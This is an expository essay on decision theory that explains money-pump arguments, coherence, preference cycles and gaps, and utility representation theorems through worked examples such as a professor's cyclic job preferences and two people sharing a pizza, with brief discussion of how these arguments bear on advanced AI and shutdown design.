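# Contradictory desires, coherence and utility functions

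## What counts as a contradiction between desires

Decision theory studies the reasoning behind choices. In this field, an agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but sometimes a household, a company or a machine. Agents want many things at once, and these wants often conflict. Some conflicts only make a choice hard, while others indicate a fault that the agent would do better to repair. According to a well-known argument, an agent whose preferences contradict one another will needlessly lose things it values, and once it has removed the contradictions it will behave as if it were maximising a single quantity, called utility.

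### The argument in three steps

The first step goes from inconsistent preferences to dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and as good in all the others. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay for the reference site Arbital, gives an example. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. Without trading, she would have had 3 more apples and the same number of oranges, so she did badly however much she likes oranges. She gave 4 apples for each orange she bought but sold oranges for 2 apples and then 3, so no single exchange rate can justify all three trades.

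An agent can lose in this way without an opponent, simply by wasting time or effort. The same essay borrows an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will spend a great deal of time in taxis. The drivers collect fares, but nobody benefits from the lost time. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes two people who want to go to different places and keep swapping the driver's seat, and a company that cycles through three chief executives with different plans. Most of the effort in both cases is wasted, even though nobody is trying to undermine anyone else.

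Exploitation requires a second party who spots the inconsistency and arranges trades to profit from it. The standard case is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it started with and less money. An agent can avoid exploitation by never meeting such a trader or by refusing to deal with one, but neither prevents waste, so the argument holds even when nobody is trying to exploit the agent.

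The second step goes from the loss to a repair. Grace sees three ways this could happen. The agent itself has an incentive to reform; designers have an incentive to produce more consistent agents, and selection procedures that reward success tend to favor them; and consistent agents have some advantage in competition with inconsistent ones. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which Grace is the primary author, gives four conditions for the first route, any of which can fail. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to bother about, which it isn't for someone who stands to lose a penny a year to a cycle among pizza toppings. The agent must treat the loss as a reason to change, and not conclude that losing the money was fine because each trade was good. And it must be able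 to alter its own preferences.

Writers on AI have made this second step in stronger and weaker forms. Omohundro (2008) claimed that self-improving systems will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* makes a conditional claim: if the process that made a system powerful also removed all the self-defeating behaviour that humans can see, the system will probably look to humans as if it has a consistent utility function. Grace argues only that there is an incentive to become consistent, which does not mean it will happen. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become consistent and have not managed it. She guesses that a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on a fixed rate of twelve than to develop a new passion for dolphins. If she is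 right, becoming more consistent mostly refines existing desires.

The third step concludes that, because the preferences left after the repair are consistent, a utility function can describe them. A utility function assigns a number to each option so that the agent prefers the option with the higher number. This step has much stronger mathematical support than the other two, provided that the remaining preferences meet some exact conditions.

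### Wanting two things at once

A person who wants both cake and good health has conflicting desires, but that alone doesn't make them inconsistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. A desire in this sense is for one feature of outcomes, such as sweetness, health or salary, while a preference ranks one whole option over another, taking all the desires together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) draws the same distinction between partial and total preferences. It describes a common way to derive total preferences from partial ones, which is to score each option on each feature, weight the scores, and add them up.

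For cake and health the sum is *U* = *p* + *w* × *h*, where *p* is the pleasure an option gives, *h* its effect on health, and *w* the weight of health relative to pleasure. With some invented scores:

| Option | Pleasure (*p*) | Health (*h*) | *U* if *w* = 2 | *U* if *w* = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large slice | 8 | −5 | −2 | 5.5 |
| Small slice | 5 | −1 | 3 | 4.5 |
| No cake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

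Pleasure favours the large slice, then the small one, then none, and health favours the reverse, so the two desires conflict on every pair of options. Yet someone with a weight of 2 still has a consistent ranking (small slice, no cake, large slice), and so does someone with a weight of ½ (large slice, small slice, no cake). Any fixed weight gives each option a single number, so the resulting ranking cannot be circular.

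Inconsistency arises when the weight changes from one comparison to the next. Suppose the eater gives health a weight of ½ when choosing between the two slices, reasoning that either one does harm anyway, but a weight of 2 whenever eating no cake is an option. The same two desires then produce a cycle: the large slice beats the small one (5.5 to 4.5), the small slice beats no cake (3 to 0), and no cake beats the large slice (0 to −2).

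Adding up scores is convenient, but it assumes that the features contribute independently, so that a given pleasure counts for as much in sickness as in health. Where this assumption fails, the formula has to be more complicated, though the agent may still be consistent. Combining the features is harder for an agent that has only a ranking on each one, and no scores. According to the encyclopedia's entry on preferences, Steedman and Krause proved in 1986 that no rule for combining such rankings can satisfy four plausible conditions and also produce an overall ranking without gaps or cycles. Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that the weights exist before the choice. Robert Nozick held that deciding partly consists in assigning them.

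### Forms of trouble

The plainest case is a cycle, in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Two other kinds of contradiction are reversals between a single pair of options. In the first, the preference reverses when only the time has changed, as when someone resolves at breakfast to skip dessert that evening and then orders it. This doesn't count as a contradiction if the diner has learned in the meantime that the kitchen has an excellent pastry chef, because that is new information. In the second, the preference depends on how the question is asked. A customer may accept a price with a discount for paying early but reject the same terms when the seller describes them as a surcharge for paying late. We would expect this if people construct their overall preferences when asked for them, as Payne, Bettman and Johnson argued in 1993.

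Variation between attempts, where an agent answers the same question in the same words differently on different occasions, need not come from a conflict among desires. Each answer may be sensible on its own. The encyclopedia's entry on desire gives the example of a person who is more disposed to act for a child's welfare when awake and cheerful than when sleepy and low, although it seems wrong to say that the person wants the child's welfare any less. The desire is steady, but its effect on behaviour varies. Revising such an agent's preferences would not help much, because the fault lies in how those preferences lead to action.

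The remaining case is a preference gap, where an agent neither ranks two options nor holds them equal. A gap can look like indifference, but slightly improving one option distinguishes them. Someone indifferent between two job offers will take whichever adds a hundred pounds to the salary, while someone with a gap between careers in law and music still won't prefer law if it pays a hundred pounds more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes it as doubtful, for example, that an agent should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

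A gap is not obviously an inconsistency. An agent with a cycle holds judgments that cannot all fit into one order, whereas an agent with a gap lacks a judgment, which contradicts nothing. Many philosophers therefore hold that rationality constrains the judgments an agent has but does not require one about every pair. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, add the milder demand that it be possible to fill the gaps without breaking any other rule. Reflection fills some gaps, because the agent already had a ranking but had not worked it out. Others could be filled in several ways, and some may never be filled, as with a choice between losing the pyramids of Giza and losing the giant panda. An agent may also not need to fill a gap. For example, someone who knows which of five objects is best can choose without ranking the other four.

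Revealed preference theory, which is popular among economists, defines preference as what an agent would choose. Under this definition, an agent that must choose has a preference about every pair of options, so its preferences cannot have gaps. Most philosophers take preference to be a judgment that explains choice, and on that view someone with a gap can pick an option without preferring it.

### From a ranking to numbers

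For a finite set of options, an agent's ranking has a utility function if and only if it is complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent finds one at least as good as the other, so no pair is left unranked. Transitivity means that if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, it also finds C at least as good as A. This rules out cycles, such as preferring B to A, C to B, and A to C.

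Each option's number can be the count of options that it is at least as good as, including itself. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is also at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A's count is no smaller than B's. If A is strictly better, its count is larger, because it includes A and B's does not. Completeness ensures that the agent compares every pair, as the numbers do. For the eater who gives health a weight of 2, the small slice gets 3, no cake 2 and the large slice 1. Conversely, the order given by any list of numbers is complete and transitive, so no list can match a ranking with a cycle or a gap. If a ranking has gaps but no cycles, some lists still respect every preference the agent has, but they also rank pairs that the agent does not.

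The three-step argument has a weak point here. Even if fear of loss leads an agent to remove its cycles, a utility function follows only if the agent also fills its gaps, and nothing so far has shown that gaps cause it any loss.

Larry Temkin has argued against transitivity on the grounds that the feature that matters can properly depend on which options are being compared. Speed might matter between the first two cars, safety between the second and third, and beauty between the first and third. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better". If the comparison changes what a car offers, a full description of that option should include the change. Otherwise, the car's value should stay the same. Broome's reply saves transitivity, but a defender who redescribes options freely enough can make any choices look transitive.

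Numbers that record only the order of someone's preferences can't guide choices between gambles, because their averages depend on arbitrary numbering. An even chance of options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of options numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Renumbering the top option from 5 to 10 preserves the order but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now has the higher average. Comparing gambles requires knowing how far apart the options are, and Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, saw that lotteries can measure this distance. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then raise the chance of Cardiff in a lottery between the two until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If that happens when the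 chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok's utility is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾. This is the lottery's expected utility, the average of its possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.

This method assumes that the traveller judges lotteries by expected utility. A theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944 gives four axioms that preferences must satisfy for this to hold. The first two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries as well as to sure things. The third, continuity, requires that, given a worst, a middle and a best option, some lottery between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the middle one. The fourth, independence, requires that if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery with some chance of B, and otherwise C, is at least as good as one with the same chance of A, and otherwise C. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy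 all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function on the outcomes. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales.

Continuity seems unreasonable to some people, who say they would not accept any risk of death for ten dollars. The usual reply is that the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note. Independence has drawn more criticism, because many people knowingly violate it when one option has a certain outcome.

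The theorem is a representation result. It connects a pattern in preferences with the existence of a function, and neither its axioms nor its conclusion involves loss or exploitation. Commentators often miss this. For example, *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's argument on the forum LessWrong, describes the theorem as showing that other agents or the environment can exploit any decision process that does not maximise expected utility. That is a different claim and needs a different proof, and people disagree about whether anyone has one. The assessment is right, though, that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximiser.

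The existence of a utility function also doesn't show that anything in the agent computes it. A hospital administrator who saves as many lives as the budget allows will act as if each life had a consistent price in dollars, but he may never have thought of such a price. Leonard Savage's later theorem derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* makes the similar point that these derived numbers need not match what the agent actually believes and wants. Some critics go further and object that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function if there is enough freedom in describing outcomes.

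## A professor whose preferences run in a circle

In the best-known money pump, a dean has three contracts for a professor he is hiring: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The professor wants both rank and money. When two salaries differ by only $500, he chooses by rank, so he prefers A to B and B to C. When they differ by $1,000, he chooses by salary, so he prefers C to A. Both desires are ordinary and each comparison makes sense alone, but the three preferences form a cycle.

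Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes how the dean profits. The professor arrives with contract A. The dean hints that C might be available, and the professor pays him $20 for the swap. The professor then pays $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. He now has his original contract and $60 less. He followed a dominated strategy, because refusing every offer would have left him with the same job and the $60. The dean can repeat the cycle for another $60 each time, as long as the professor weighs rank and salary in the same way.

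People with ordinary psychology can have preferences that form a cycle. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, traces some cycles to comparisons where people ignore a small difference on one feature, even though several such differences together matter to them. In one of his examples, people save time by walking across a lawn. One more crossing never does visible damage, so each extra crossing looks like an improvement, but after enough crossings the lawn is so damaged that the walkers would prefer never to have started. The professor likewise overlooks a salary gap of $500 but not one of $1,000.

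Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes first published the example in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955) and credited Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation with inspiring it. Their "Mr. S." pays a department head $25 to move from C to B and another $25 to move from B to A. He is walking away satisfied when the head calls him back to offer him C. The term "money pump" appeared ten years later, and Gustafsson doubts that Davidson and his coauthors even meant to show that Mr. S. pays for something he could have kept for nothing. Their main complaint was that he cannot choose rationally. They took a rational choice to be an option to which the chooser prefers no other, and whichever contract Mr. S. picks, he prefers another. They would have reconsidered if he had changed his mind between choices, because his choices would then not all be evidence about the same ranking.

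Rabinowicz disputes that cyclic preferences make it impossible to choose. He takes a preference between two contracts to be a judgment about a choice between just those two. When all three are on offer, the professor might reasonably judge them equally worthy of choice. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can make some such judgment about the whole set, and vicious if not. A professor with a benign cycle can therefore answer the 1955 complaint, but the dean can still take his money.

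### Putting a price on rank

The professor prefers A to B and B to C, so each step up in rank is worth more than $500 of salary to him. Two steps should then be worth more than $1,000, yet he won't give up $1,000 for both. He can remove the contradiction by setting a fixed price per step and adding it to the salary once for an associate professor, twice for a full professor and not at all for an assistant professor.

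| Contract | Salary | Steps of rank | Score at $700 a step | Score at $300 a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full professor | $5,000 | 2 | 6,400 | 5,600 |
| B, associate professor | $5,500 | 1 | 6,200 | 5,800 |
| C, assistant professor | $6,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

Each column of scores is a utility function, and either one stops the money pump, but they lead the professor to different jobs. At $700 a step, he keeps A and turns down every offer. At $300, he pays the dean $20 to move from A to C, which he prefers, and then stays there.

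Other repairs are also possible. A uniform price never makes B the winner, because A wins above $500, C wins below $500, and all three contracts score 6,000 at exactly $500. But B can win if the two promotions have different prices. At $650 for the first promotion and $300 for the second, A scores 5,950, B 6,150 and C 6,000. The professor can get any of the six strict orders of the three contracts by varying the two prices. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* makes the same point about three pizza toppings, where any consistent order would keep a person from paying to go in circles.

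Choosing the order that changes his existing preferences least doesn't settle it either, because the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B each reverse only one of his three preferences, and each puts a different contract at the top. To pick one, he needs more information, such as how strongly he holds each preference or what he thinks of rank after a few years in the job. Someone who knew only that the professor would become consistent could predict that he would stop paying to swap contracts in a circle, but not which contract he would sign.

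### A professor who sees the trades coming

So far the professor has treated each offer as if it were the last. If the dean knows what is coming and the professor doesn't, the loss may show only that the dean is better informed. Gustafsson therefore requires that a money pump work on someone who knows all the offers in advance, and the standard version fails this test. The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that a person who knows which offers are coming can refuse a trade and stop the pump.

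The usual way to model foresight is backward induction, in which an agent works out what it would do at the last choice, uses that prediction at the choice before, and so on back to the start. Suppose the dean will make three offers and will stop as soon as the professor refuses one. At the last offer, the professor would hold B and would pay to get A. Accepting B at the second offer therefore means ending up with A and less money, while refusing means keeping C. He prefers C, so he would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to C, which he prefers to A. He takes the first trade, refuses the second and ends up as an assistant professor. He has paid one bribe for a contract he preferred to his old one, and his preferences are still circular.

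Rabinowicz had argued that foresight stops the pump, but in 1997 he found a version that works on a professor with foresight. The dean must repeat any offer the professor refuses, up to a total of three offers. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, retells this with an ice-cream seller and explains why the repeated offers matter. Refusing the first trade doesn't guarantee that a customer will keep what she has, because she might accept a later one.

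The professor would accept any third offer, since the dean always offers him a contract he prefers to the one he holds. If he accepted the first offer, he holds C when the second arrives. Accepting would get him B, which he would then pay a small amount to trade for A. If he refused, the dean would repeat the offer and he would end up with B. He prefers A, even after paying, to B, so he would accept. If he refused the first offer, he still holds A when the dean repeats it. Accepting would get him C and then B, while refusing again would leave him with C. He prefers B to C, so he would accept. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to A with a payment, and refusing it leads to B. Since he prefers A even after paying, he accepts all three trades and pays for the contract he started with.

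This reasoning depends on a contested assumption. To decide what to do now, the professor must predict what he would do after refusing an offer he ought to have accepted, and he must expect to be perfectly rational from then on. But a person who has just chosen irrationally has some reason to doubt his next choice, and if he predicts further mistakes, the pump can fail. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz, 2001) describes another pump that avoids this assumption, and *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a simpler one that also avoids it.

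In the simpler pump, the dean asks for money at the start. The professor holds A, and the dean offers to go away for $20. If the professor doesn't pay, the dean will offer to trade him B for A, and if he refuses that, C for A. Both trades are free. The professor would accept the last offer because he prefers C to A. Refusing B would therefore leave him with C, and he prefers B to C, so he would accept B. So he can either pay $20 and remain a full professor or end up as an associate professor, and he prefers to pay. He could keep A for free by refusing all three offers, but he knows that if he didn't pay, he would accept B.

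The recommended choice here ends the game at once, so the argument needs less trust. The professor only has to trust his own judgment at points he can reach without making a mistake. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives a proof by contradiction. Suppose he could reach the last offer without having made a mistake. He would then still be rational and would take C, so turning down B a moment earlier would have been a mistake. He therefore cannot reach the last offer without a mistake. The same reasoning shows that he cannot reach the offer of B without one, so he should have paid at the start.

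Some critics object that an endless series of offers could trap even someone with consistent preferences, so pumps of this sort would count against those preferences too. Imagine a dean who offers a little more money each time, but takes it all back and charges a fee if the professor never stops accepting. Accepting each offer looks better than stopping, but accepting all of them loses money. Gustafsson answers that a consistent agent can avoid this loss by looking ahead. If rationality required accepting every later offer, the professor could predict this and would refuse the first one, so rationality cannot require accepting them all. Gustafsson concedes that nobody in this situation can take all the available money, and therefore treats only paying for what one could have kept as a sign of irrationality, not every failure to collect a sure gain.

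### Sticking to a plan

A professor who is about to pay $20 to be rid of the dean might wonder why he can't decide to refuse every offer and then do so. The philosopher Ned McClennen defended this policy, which he called resolute choice. The agent adopts a plan and carries it out, even at points where it would have chosen otherwise without the plan. A resolute professor keeps A and his money. His preferences don't change, so he would still take C if someone offered him a fresh choice between A and C next week. The contradiction no longer shows in his dealings with the dean because he is following his plan.

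Rabinowicz points out that the policy works best when the cycle is benign. The professor can adopt a plan and resolutely follow it only if he judges some final outcome worth aiming at when all of them are open.

Gustafsson argues that resoluteness looks unattractive once its defenders explain how it works. Suppose the professor has refused twice and the dean offers him C for A. If he then prefers C, taking everything he cares about into account, refusing means acting against his own preference, which Gustafsson considers irrational. If adopting the plan has changed his preferences so that he now prefers A, his preferences are no longer cyclic, which concedes the point to critics of cycles. The plan might also make him unable to accept, but this is hard to believe when he has a pen in his hand and the contract in front of him. If he does have a way to bind himself, that is an option the original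 problem didn't include, and it may cost him more than he would lose to the dean.

The defender's best remaining reply is that the professor cares about keeping to his plans. His choice at the last offer is then between A with his plan kept and C with his plan broken, and he may well prefer the former. Gustafsson replies that any reason the professor had for the plan has lapsed by then. Even when he made the plan, he preferred C to A, and he meant to refuse C only as part of keeping A without paying. On this view, caring about the plan for its own sake, or about having been exploited earlier, is like caring about a sunk cost.

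This reply assumes, as all of these pumps do, that only the options still open should affect whether a choice is rational. Gustafsson calls this premise decision-tree separability. To defend it against someone who values keeping resolutions, he has to hold that some things are irrational to care about. He acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal decision theory, which would leave what to care about up to the agent. Many people do value sticking to their decisions. Their behaviour will look circular if we record only contracts and money, but consistent if we also record broken plans, and the pump gives no independent reason to leave the broken plans out.

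Rabinowicz takes a position between the two. He agrees that the dean cannot exploit a resolute professor, but denies that rationality requires resoluteness, because he thinks rationality applies to each action and not to whole sequences. He also denies that exploitability alone shows that the professor's preferences are irrational. A persistent bookmaker can exploit people whose present beliefs do not fit the beliefs they expect to hold later, and Rabinowicz uses this comparison to question whether exploitability must prove irrationality. He concludes that anyone who thinks cyclic preferences are irrational needs a different argument. Levy is similarly doubtful in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*. The standard objections to money pumps describe ways to escape exploitation without fixing whatever was wrong with the preferences, and Levy argues that parallel objections apply to a newer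 version of the pump designed to avoid the standard ones.

Gustafsson's answer relies on the principle that whether a person is rational shouldn't depend on luck, such as which deans he happens to meet. So if some preferences would force their owner to act irrationally in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, and it doesn't matter how unlikely the dean is. This also limits what the argument can establish. Gustafsson says explicitly that he isn't trying to show that cycles are likely to do harm or that getting rid of them is useful.

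### A pump for gambles

The professor is an expected utility maximiser only if his preferences over gambles also satisfy independence, which means that mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options never changes which one he prefers.

Suppose someone prefers $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because now she risks getting nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. Many people would find both preferences reasonable. Together they violate independence, because the second pair of options is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each (two thirds of an even chance is one in three).

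Gustafsson shows how a trader can take her money. She starts with the one-in-three chance of $3 million, which comes in two stages. She has a two-in-three chance of reaching the second stage, where she has an even chance of the prize. Before the first stage, the trader offers to leave her alone for a small fee. If she refuses to pay and reaches the second stage, he will offer her $1 million for sure in place of the even chance of $3 million. She knows she would accept, so refusing to pay would give her a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less than her original gamble, even after the fee. She therefore pays to keep a gamble she could have kept for free by refusing both offers, and she ends up poorer by the fee however the chances turn out.

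This pump needs no new principle about what she may prefer, but it relies more heavily on separability. Separability requires her to treat the even chance of $3 million exactly as she would if she had not just survived a risk to get it. The economist Mark Machina rejected this requirement for gambles, holding that risks an agent has already borne can properly affect its next choice. On his view, she can turn down the sure million at the second stage because she is still playing the long shot she chose at the start.

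The pump also works against only some violations of independence. Suppose she prefers the sure million to the even chance of $3 million but is indifferent between the two mixed gambles. The axiom used in the expected utility theorem forbids this too. To extend the pump to this case, Gustafsson reduces the sure million by so little that she still prefers it to the even chance. The mixed gamble containing the reduced million should now be worse than the original, and therefore worse than the one-in-three chance of $3 million. The trader can then exploit her. But this argument assumes that her preferences are complete and transitive, and that lowering a prize makes a gamble worse.

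Continuity, the remaining axiom, is the hardest to defend in this way. Someone who won't accept any risk of death for a second candy bar would pay a fixed sum to remove such a risk, however small. A trader could collect that sum and almost certainly give nothing in return, which Gustafsson describes as nearly a money pump. He grants that this argument relies on a principle that may be less plausible than the rule against paying for what one could have kept.

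### Whether the professor has a reason to change

Katja Grace has asked whether an agent with cyclic preferences has any reason, by its own standards, to change them. An onlooker with consistent preferences would say the professor wasted $60. But the professor bought three contracts in turn, and he preferred each one to the one before by more than $20. It is not obvious why he should change his preferences because of the overall loss and ignore the three improvements.

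Grace also argues that a small inconsistency can spread. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. They would swap $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, so they implicitly value $2 and $1 equally. Repeating the trades makes any sum equal to any other, and so makes everything with a dollar price, such as a loaf of bread, equal in value too. If everything is worth the same, becoming more consistent is no better than becoming less so. Yet slightly inconsistent people don't feel indifferent to everything, and they seem to Grace to become more consistent over time. She wanted an argument that would explain this and might also apply to minds unlike ours.

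The most convincing answer compares the end of the series directly with the beginning, a comparison that isn't part of the cycle. The professor has the same contract and $60 less. Rank and salary don't conflict here, so he can dislike the result without deciding how to weigh them. The three improvements can't make up for the loss, because he gave up each contract as he acquired the next. He would have gained something for his money only if he enjoyed the trading itself, and an agent that cares more about the trades than about their outcome may have no reason to reform. The same comparison explains why he should want fewer cycles, since each extra one is another chance to pay and get nothing back. It also suggests why inconsistency often stays local, because people who notice that they have less money than before don't usually follow a chain of trades to the conclusion that they have lost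 nothing.

This gives the professor a reason not to complete the circle of trades, but not a reason to change his preferences. He could keep all three and regularly compare what he holds now with what he held three trades ago. That habit doesn't help when the dean asks for $20 at the start. The professor knows that paying will leave him worse off than he is now, but he pays because he expects that he would otherwise trade A away later. If he could lose his preference for C over A before the dean asked, he would keep A without paying, which is better by his present preferences than paying to keep it.

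Not every repair would suit him equally well. If he came to rank C first, he would refuse to pay and end up with C, which he also prefers to paying for A. If he came to rank B first, he would end up with B, which he now considers worse than paying for A. So his present preferences favour two of these repairs over staying as he is, and favour the one that leads to C over the one that leads to A, although ranking C first and B last means giving up his preference for B over C. But to benefit from either repair, he would have to expect such a dean and be able to change his preferences before the dean starts making offers.

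## Two people who must share one pizza

The professor could compare any two contracts, but his preferences were circular. Groups often have a different problem. Even when every member's preferences are consistent, the group may have no preference between some of its options. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that these gaps also cause losses, and that a group can avoid the losses by agreeing to act like a single utility maximiser.

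In their example, John and David must share one pizza. They score the toppings differently:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese only | 0 | 0 |

They hold one pizza at a time and get a few chances to swap it for another. Either man can veto a swap, so they accept only pizzas that both prefer to the one they have. As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, since both men do. They have no joint preference between mushroom and anchovy, because John prefers mushroom and David prefers anchovy. They have none between anchovy and pepperoni either.

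No utility function fits these preferences. Suppose we give two toppings the same number whenever the pair won't swap either for the other. Mushroom then gets the same number as anchovy, and anchovy the same as pepperoni, so mushroom ties with pepperoni. But both men prefer pepperoni. As with the careers in law and music, improving one option (here from mushroom to pepperoni) doesn't make it preferred to the other. We could instead require only that the numbers put pepperoni above mushroom, but they would still have to rank anchovy. Putting it above pepperoni gives David's ranking, putting it below mushroom gives John's, and putting it between them gives a ranking that neither man holds.

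The gaps can leave both of them worse off. Suppose they have a mushroom pizza, and a neighbour offers to swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap, and David would have vetoed the second if John had allowed the first. They keep the mushroom pizza, although both would prefer pepperoni and could have got it through the two swaps.

Four years earlier, Wentworth had held that there was nothing wrong with preferences like these, because an agent that refuses to trade in either direction can't be led through a cycle of trades that leaves it worse off. He had also argued that any agent whose preferences have gaps but no cycles, choosing among finitely many options, behaves like a committee of utility maximisers, which he called subagents, each with a veto. A subagent can be a person in a group or a part of one agent modelled as having its own utility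 function, so a single indecisive diner could behave exactly as John and David do. Wentworth thought that such committees might describe human minds, and that they did describe financial markets. Each trader maximises a utility function, but the trades the market as a whole will accept depend on how wealth is spread among the traders, and no trader gives wealth away just to make the market's preferences more coherent. The AI researcher Nate Soares persuaded him that this model overlooked traders' ability to sign contracts as well as exchange goods.

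### Lifting the vetoes

Under the contract, John promises not to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now ranks sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. A utility function can represent that order.

Each man loses something by keeping his promise, so whether both gain from the contract depends on how often each swap comes up. Suppose that nine times out of ten they are offered a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, and the tenth time a swap from mushroom to anchovy. Under the contract, David would lose 1 point in each of the nine cases and gain 2 points in the tenth, an average loss of 0.7, so he would refuse to sign.

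Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. As soon as the men sign, a random draw decides which promises take effect. If David's promise has a one-in-nine chance of taking effect, pepperoni replaces anchovy one time in ten, and anchovy replaces mushroom one time in ten. Anchovy is then as common as before, but pepperoni has replaced some of the mushroom. Each man gains 0.1 points on average.

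The same trick works when offers are less predictable. Suppose they start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the four pizzas they don't hold. The chances of ending up with each pizza are as follows:

| | Both vetoes kept | Both vetoes lifted | John's lifted, David's lifted with probability ⅔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4/64 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Anchovy | 9/64 | 7/64 | 9/64 |
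| Pepperoni | 14/64 | 19/64 | 17/64 |
| Sausage | 37/64 | 37/64 | 37/64 |
| John's average score | 3.23 | 3.34 | 3.28 |
| David's average score | 3.23 | 3.25 | 3.28 |

Both men gain here even if they just lift both vetoes, but John gets most of the benefit. The right randomisation shifts a probability of 3/64 from mushroom to pepperoni and changes nothing else.

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and some third option, as with pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy. Their argument has two halves, one for agents with strongly incomplete preferences and one for all other agents.

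For a strongly incomplete agent, some randomised contract always helps. Raising the chance that John's promise takes effect makes anchovy continuously more common, and raising David's chance makes it continuously less common. If anchovy is more common with both chances at 1 than it was under the vetoes, lowering John's chance reduces it. If it is less common, lowering David's chance increases it. Lowering that chance to 0 would bring anchovy back to its old frequency or past it, so some value between 0 and 1 restores the old frequency exactly. The only remaining change is from the worse option to the better one.

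If the preferences are not strongly incomplete, a utility function fits them. We can group options together when the agent has no preference between them. Suppose the agent prefers *x* to *y*, and *z* is another option in *y*'s group. The agent must have some preference between *x* and *z*, or the three options would be strongly incomplete. It can't prefer *z* to *x*, because it prefers *x* to *y* and would then have to prefer *z* to *y*. So it prefers *x* to *z*. Repeating this step shows that the agent prefers everything in *x*'s group to everything in *y*'s group, and numbering the groups from worst to best gives a utility function.

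Together, the two halves imply that only preferences with a utility function are stable. An agent with any other preferences could still gain by signing another contract. A single agent with gaps in its preferences can do the equivalent by committing itself in advance or changing its own preferences.

Wentworth and Lorell offer this as an intuitive argument, not a rigorous proof, and they point out several unresolved problems. A mushroom pizza might be worth holding because nearby vegetarians will trade sausage for it, but its value then falls as the time for trading runs out. A fixed ranking of toppings then isn't enough, and the contract has to specify a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. The two men sharing the pizza also plan for the future when they sign the contract but, oddly, ignore it when they vote on a swap. Wentworth and Lorell reply that this can happen when a designer,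 or evolution, shapes the preferences of an agent that doesn't itself look ahead.

### Whether a theorem rules out gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley had a practical interest in the question. He had proposed giving AI systems preference gaps between shutting down earlier and later, so that they would have no reason to use resources to influence the timing. This plan may fail if agents tend to fill their preference gaps.

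According to Thornley, no theorem shows that an agent without a utility function is liable to follow a dominated strategy. The theorems that writers on AI usually cite fall short in different ways. Dominated strategies do not appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem or its relatives. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It covers policies for choosing actions in response to observations, where a policy is dominated if another does better in some circumstances and worse in none. The theorem shows that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a positive chance. However, it assumes that the agent's preferences in each circumstance are complete and transitive. To apply it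 to John and David, we would first have to decide whether a policy that yields anchovy does better or worse than one that yields pepperoni, which the pair has not decided.

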